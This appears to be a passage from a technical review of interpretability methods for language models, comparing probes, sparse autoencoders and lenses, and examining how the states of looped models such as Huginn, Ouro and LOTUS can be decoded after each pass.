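The method in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* uses a language model to complete candidate phrases from the source text and a clue to the first word, so it needs no stored list. It then derives a direction from each phrase's text alone and compares that direction with the vector under study. Its tests covered only middle layers.

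### Cost, supervision and invented content

An NLA takes far more computation than a probe, which needs one weighted sum per position. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs to raise the FVE for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 from 0.38 to 0.71. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so they consider it impractical to describe every position in a text of more than about ten thousand tokens.

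| Method | What people supply | Cost | Risk of invented content | Early-layer evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled texts for each concept | Very low | Low, but it may detect a related word | Word meanings and identities |
| SAE with input labels | Texts to search for each label | High to train, low to run | Low in the features, higher in the labels | Disease words at about L27 |
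| Query Lens | A trained SAE | One pass per feature and sampled text | Moderate | Output scores of 4.6% at about L27 |
| Patchscopes | A second prompt | Low | High | A full name by about L15 |
| Activation oracle | Questions with known answers | Moderate | High, since the question gives cues | None |
| NLA | Summaries to start training | Very high | High for details, lower for themes | None |
| Template lens | A list of words and phrases | Low to run | Moderate, since it can skip ahead | No accuracy figures |

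Methods that describe a vector in full sentences can discover unexpected concepts, but they are also the most able to add concepts that the vector doesn't contain. Researchers could measure how much a describing model adds by testing it at L0, where the vector for "sushi" holds only the word. If the description mentions Japan at L0, the same description at L5 is no evidence that the first five layers added anything. If "Japan" first appears at L5, and a probe trained on other foods detects the country at the same depth, the evidence that those layers added it is much stronger.

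Most of these readers also need separate training for every layer, because each layer has its own format. That problem should be smaller in a looped model, which applies the same layers on every pass.

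## Decoding a looped model after every pass

In an ordinary model, training fits the output matrix only to the last layer's format. A looped model runs a text through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Its state returns to the same point in the network after every pass, so the layers that turn the final state into words might also decode the earlier states. If so, researchers could follow a computation from pass to pass without fitting a lens.

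*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), which covers five looped models, states that decoding after each pass "needs no approximation", because every pass ends at the same point in the network as the final pass. That is true of the architecture, but whether the output layers can decode the earlier states also depends on the model's training.

### Two ways to build a loop

Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, repeats only its middle. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, who describe it in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), divide its eight layers into three groups. Two input layers, the prelude P, turn the text x into a set of vectors e. Four layers, the core R, then run as many times as the user chooses. Two output layers, the coda C, turn the result into probabilities for the next token. For r passes,

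e = P(x)

s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}), for i = 1 to r

p = C(s_r)

The starting state s_0 is random noise. The core receives e again on every pass, so the text stays available however much the state changes. With 32 passes, the text goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes versions of Ouro with 24 and 48 layers, both of which run their whole stack four times. Ouro has no separate input or output layers, so the state after any pass can be turned into a prediction with only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) explains that in Huginn an earlier state must also go through the coda, the model's separate output layers. Ouro's later passes do not receive the text again, so they can use only what the earlier passes preserved.

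### Why shared weights are not enough

A looped model uses the same core weights on every pass. The core has to process the state after pass 1 and the state after pass 10, so both should be in a format it can use. A shared format is therefore likely, though not guaranteed, which is the reason to try decoding the state after every pass.

Suppose, as in the earlier two-word example, that the output step uses a vector's first entry as the score for "cat" and its second as the score for "dog". The repeated block rotates every vector a quarter turn anticlockwise. A cat vector of (3, 0) becomes (0, 3), then (−3, 0), then (0, −3) and, after the fourth pass, (3, 0) again. The final output is "cat", but decoding the state after either of the first two passes gives "dog".

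If developers always ran four passes and graded only the last output, training would not penalize a model whose state after one or two passes decoded to "dog" for a cat. If training sometimes stopped after one or two passes, that wrong output would raise the loss. Varying the number of passes therefore pushes the model towards states that the output layers can decode after any pass.

Both training recipes do something like this. Geiping and colleagues drew a random number of passes for each training text and graded only the output after the last pass. Training on a 20-pass run therefore doesn't directly reward the model for having a readable state after pass 5. But that state is identical to the final state of a 5-pass run with the same starting noise, and the random draw allowed runs that short. Decoding it with the coda gives the exact output the model would have produced if it had stopped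 there. But some numbers of passes came up less often than others, so the coda may work less well on states from the first few passes.

Zhu and colleagues graded Ouro's output after every pass. The loss is

L = Σ q(t) L_t − β H(q)

Here L_t is the next-token loss after pass t, and q(t) is the probability that a small built-in gate assigns to stopping there. H(q) is largest when the gate spreads its probability evenly, so the last term, with weight β, pushes the gate to give every pass some probability. Training therefore fits the unembedding matrix to all four states directly.

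Two measurements support the idea that the passes share a format. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to predict from a model's state whether its answer would be correct. Probes trained on the second or third pass worked on the fourth pass without measurable loss. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports that J-lenses fitted separately to different passes of Huginn were almost identical (cosine 0.9991) when they started at the same distance from their targets.

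Scores after different numbers of passes show where decoding gives useful answers. The table reports scores on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which guessing scores 25%. Ouro was also given eight worked examples, so the columns are not directly comparable.

| Passes | Huginn | Ouro-1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 63.9% |
| 4 | 49.1% | 84.0% |
| 8 | 65.1% | 82.1% |
| 16 | 69.5% | – |
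| 32 | 69.9% | – |

*Depth-recurrent LM probe artifacts* ran Ouro-1.4B well past the four passes used in its later training. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 20.3% after one pass to 79.0% after four, then fell to 10.8% after 16 and 1.7% after 20, although the weights and the output step stayed the same. The scores don't show whether the state lost the answer or moved to a format that the unembedding matrix can't decode.

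Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that Huginn's states quickly settle, so further passes barely change them, while Ouro's keep drifting. Huginn is therefore safer to decode after many passes, but decoding its later passes also reveals less.

### What Ouro's outputs show

Zhu and colleagues call the decoded output of a pass "a faithful snapshot of what the model currently represents", because the training loss was applied directly to that state. But the loss rewards each pass only for predicting the next token, which supports a narrower claim. Like the tuned lens's training, it penalises a state that decodes to "Mars" when the next word is "red". We should therefore expect per-pass decoding to show a series of provisional answers rather than the steps between them.

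To test whether later passes change the answer, Zhu and colleagues gave Ouro 1,000 pairs of questions and asked whether the questions in each pair meant the same thing. Ouro's answers after the second and third passes agreed on 551 pairs, while its answers after the third and fourth passes agreed on only 361. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the passes do not merely rationalise an answer the model has already chosen.

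With only two possible answers, however, answers chosen by coin flip would match on about 500 pairs. The answers after the third and fourth passes differed more often than they matched, which could happen without any new reasoning about the individual pairs. For example, if the output was "yes" for a random 80% of the pairs after the third pass and a random 20% after the fourth, the answers would match on about 320 pairs.

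*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) uses the outputs more informatively by pairing them with an intervention. It selects two-step questions that Ouro gets wrong after the first pass and right after the third, then copies attention queries, which determine what a position retrieves from earlier ones, from the third pass into the first. If the answer decoded after the first pass becomes correct, the new queries must have helped. As controls, the experiment uses queries from other questions. The decoded answer only measures progress, while the intervention provides the evidence about how the model reaches the answer.

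*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) also pairs its readouts with interventions, because a readout alone doesn't show that later passes use the information.

### The Huginn decoding study

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for reasoning steps in Huginn's states. They used problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and told the model to give only the answer, so that it could not write down an intermediate result. With 16 passes, each question went through 68 layers, and they decoded the state after each one in two ways. The logit lens leaves out the coda. The coda lens runs the state s through the coda first:

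softmax(W_U norm(C(norm(s))))

The fourth layer of the core ends each pass, so its output is the state that the coda receives in normal use. On the first 100 questions, the rank of the model's eventual answer swung up and down within every pass, by amounts so large that the researchers plotted it on a logarithmic scale. These are typical top entries after the four layers on the sixteenth pass:

| Layer of the core | Logit lens | Coda lens |
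|---|---|---|
| First | Digits, mixed with words | "answer", "answers", "clarification" |
| Second | Digits, mixed with words | "answer", "answering", "radicals" |
| Third | Mostly digits | Mostly digits |
| Fourth | "unity", "friendships", "impulse" | Digits |

The coda lens works best at the end of a pass, as expected from the argument about training. In the fourth row, one lens returned "friendships" and the other returned plausible answers from the same vectors, so a failed readout does not show that the vectors lack the information. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer's output looks so different because both the coda and the next pass have to use it.

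After the first pass, even the coda lens did badly at this layer. For all three questions the paper prints, it returned the same five entries, including "Question" and "The". Either one pass is too few to compute anything specific, or the coda can't decode such an early state.

Lu and colleagues then looked for signs of step-by-step reasoning. They kept 67 questions that the model answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. For 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If the model worked in steps, 6 should rise in the rankings before 7. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few passes, and the final answer generally ranked higher. Around the sixth pass, the order reversed on most questions, which might mean the model was re-evaluating its answer using the intermediate result. Lu and colleagues conclude there is little evidence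 of step-by-step reasoning but do not rule it out.

Their test could easily miss it. Training rewards the coda for predicting the next token, so it discourages the coda from outputting 6 on the way to 7, just as Ouro's loss discourages "Mars". The comparison token, "the", is also a weaker control than an unrelated digit would have been. After four examples with one-digit answers, almost any digit should outrank "the", so both numbers may have risen partly because digits rose in general.

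Huginn may also perform few reasoning steps internally for decoding to find. It answered 19% of the full set of arithmetic questions correctly. On GSM8K, raising the number of passes from 4 to 32 increased its score from 3.1% to 4.9%. Letting it write out its reasoning raised the score to 24.9% under strict marking.

In a five-week project in early 2026, Tristan von Busch reproduced the differences between Huginn's layers and added logic questions. The decoded answers moved from wrong to right over successive passes, and the probabilities seemed to track the model's uncertainty. This fits the rise in Huginn's ARC-Easy scores. It does not conflict with what Lu and colleagues found, because a model can improve its guess on every pass without representing an intermediate result in a form that the coda turns into a word.

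### A J-lens for each pass

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* fitted the J-lens to both models. The researchers first used the final state as the target, as they would in an ordinary model. In Ouro-2.6B, this lens produced only punctuation for the first three passes, or three quarters of the computation. They then fitted a separate lens to each pass, using the end of that pass as the target. These lenses showed meaningful content from the second pass onward.

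The original lens had therefore missed content that the states held. The average Jacobian failed at the boundaries between passes, as the researchers showed with the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". The model has to identify Italy, which the prompt does not name. In Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer model, the average Jacobian carried "Italy" across 39 layers. In Ouro, it carried "Italy" to the end of the same pass but not from the second pass into the third, although separate checks found "Italy" on both sides of that boundary.

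Distance alone doesn't explain this, because some of the failed transfers in Ouro covered fewer layers than the successful one in Qwen. The paper's explanation is that Ouro converts its conclusions into the output format at the end of each pass, where they are scored during training. The next pass then converts them back in a non-linear way that one average matrix cannot reproduce. The comparison uses only one riddle, so we don't know how generally it holds.

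The logit lens provides separate evidence that Ouro's states change format at the pass boundaries. At the ends of the first three passes, its readouts differed from the model's final prediction by 1.7, 0.5 and 0.1 nats. One layer before the end of the fourth pass, the difference was 0.8 nats. The state 48 layers from the output was therefore easier to decode than the state one layer from it, presumably because the model was trained to make predictions only from the former.

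Huginn has no such losses between passes, but its J-lens reached back only about two passes (eight layers) from any target, so the researchers needed a series of lenses for Huginn too.

Loops also make causal tests harder. In Ouro, the researchers had to repeat a change in every remaining pass, because each pass tended to rebuild the original content. Huginn can recompute removed information, because it receives the text again on every pass.

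Grading every pass during training may affect what a model can report. When the researchers inserted a concept into Huginn's state, the model never named it in 97 trials. But when Huginn had computed something itself, they could make it express that as a different word 98% of the time. Ouro, the other looped model, did name inserted concepts. The paper links this difference to Ouro's training, but the models differ in many other ways.

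### Inside a single pass

Decoding only at the boundaries skips the layers between them. Blayney and colleagues studied those layers in Huginn, Ouro-1.4B and two other looped models. At each layer, they measured how widely attention spreads and how well a linear probe and the logit lens can each pick the right answer to an ARC-Easy question.

In most of the models, each pass went through stages like those of an entire ordinary model. Ouro's attention followed a pattern close to that of the Llama models and repeated it on the next pass. The probes generally did best in the middle of a pass, while the logit lens improved towards the end. Huginn's attention also repeated from pass to pass, but its pattern did not match any ordinary model that Blayney and colleagues knew of.

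In Ouro's later passes, the accuracy of the logit lens started high, fell, and recovered by the end of the pass. Blayney and colleagues interpret the drop as the early layers moving the state back out of the output format.

The unreadable stretch may therefore recur inside every pass. If a lens failed in the first third of each pass of Ouro-2.6B, it would fail in four stretches of 16 layers, or 64 of 192 layers. An ordinary model with an unreadable first third has the same unreadable share, but Ouro would have a readable state between these stretches. The U shape suggests that the very start of a later pass would also be readable, because the state has only just left the boundary between passes.

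In the first pass, an answer may be missing from the early layers because the model has not computed it yet. At the start of the third pass, however, the state already decodes to a good prediction, which becomes harder to read and then returns. The simplest explanation for this dip is that the state still holds much of the information in another form while the prediction is hard to read.

The model might instead discard its prediction and compute a new one from what it has stored at other positions. Zhu and colleagues found some support for this in Ouro-1.4B, where probes on the state at the end of one pass did not reliably predict the model's answer after the next pass.

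Some looped models may not have these stretches. In Huginn, the logit lens decoded digits after each of the first three layers of the core, and the coda lens decoded them after the fourth. In a Llama model that other researchers made looped, the prelude handled the early stages and the core repeated only the middle ones. So an unreadable early stretch in such a model might occur only once.

### Training states to match written steps

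Developers can train a looped model to have readable states. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) do this in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, using a method called LOTUS. They insert 150 extra positions between a maths question and its answer, in six blocks of 25, one block for each step of a written solution. They then run all of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct over these positions repeatedly, in what they count as six iterations.

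During training, the model's own output matrix decodes each position after the last iteration, and a loss compares the result with the corresponding token of the written solution. If the first step is "4 × 3 = 12", the first position should decode to the first token of that step, the second position to the second token, and so on. Another loss rewards the correct final answer.

On GSM8K, LOTUS scored 70.0%, compared with 71.5% for a model that writes its steps out, and LOTUS's reasoning phase was 2.5 times as fast. Its top decoded token matched the written solution 70.9% of the time. When LOTUS was trained without the loss on the steps, the match fell to 9.4%, but it still solved 63.3% of the problems. A looped model can therefore reason fairly well with states that its output matrix cannot turn into the written steps.

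LOTUS trains the steps to be readable only after the last iteration. When Fan and colleagues applied the loss during the loop instead, accuracy fell to 68.2%. Requiring readable steps earlier may therefore lower accuracy, although the difference is small.

A state that decodes well does not necessarily show what the model uses. The loss on the steps raised accuracy by almost seven percentage points, so it probably changed the computation and did not just make the states readable. The readouts also include numbers that appear only in valid solutions other than those in the data. These numbers reached the top five at some position 64.0% of the time, and the model gave them much higher probabilities than random control numbers.

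But LOTUS never decodes the steps when it answers a question. It computes the answer from the full vectors, and the decoded token may depend on only part of each one. A vector could decode to "12" because of one component while the model computes the answer from another, and the loss would reward the "12" either way.

Researchers could test this by changing a vector so that it decodes to "15" and checking whether the final answer changes to match. Fan and colleagues measured how well the steps can be decoded from the vectors, which does not answer this question. They also tested the method only on maths problems, where written solutions provide a clear target for every step. Such targets would be harder to find for an unspoken plan.

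### What ordinary models could gain

Decoding after every pass helps little with an ordinary model, because training never fits the output layers to the model's intermediate states. Developers can convert an ordinary model into a looped one, as Fan and colleagues did with a Llama model and as another method, LoopUS, does with Qwen3-1.7B. But conversion involves more training, which can change how the model computes, so readable states in the looped model are not good evidence about the original.

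The J-lens results suggest an experiment that needs less compute, which is to give the early layers of an ordinary model a nearer target. In Ouro, a nearer target revealed content that the original lens had missed. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* fitted such a lens to Qwen3.6-27B, from the first 24 layers to layer 24 (about L38), so its average covers at most 24 layers instead of more than 60. A second lens would still have to turn the result into words, and it would add its own errors.
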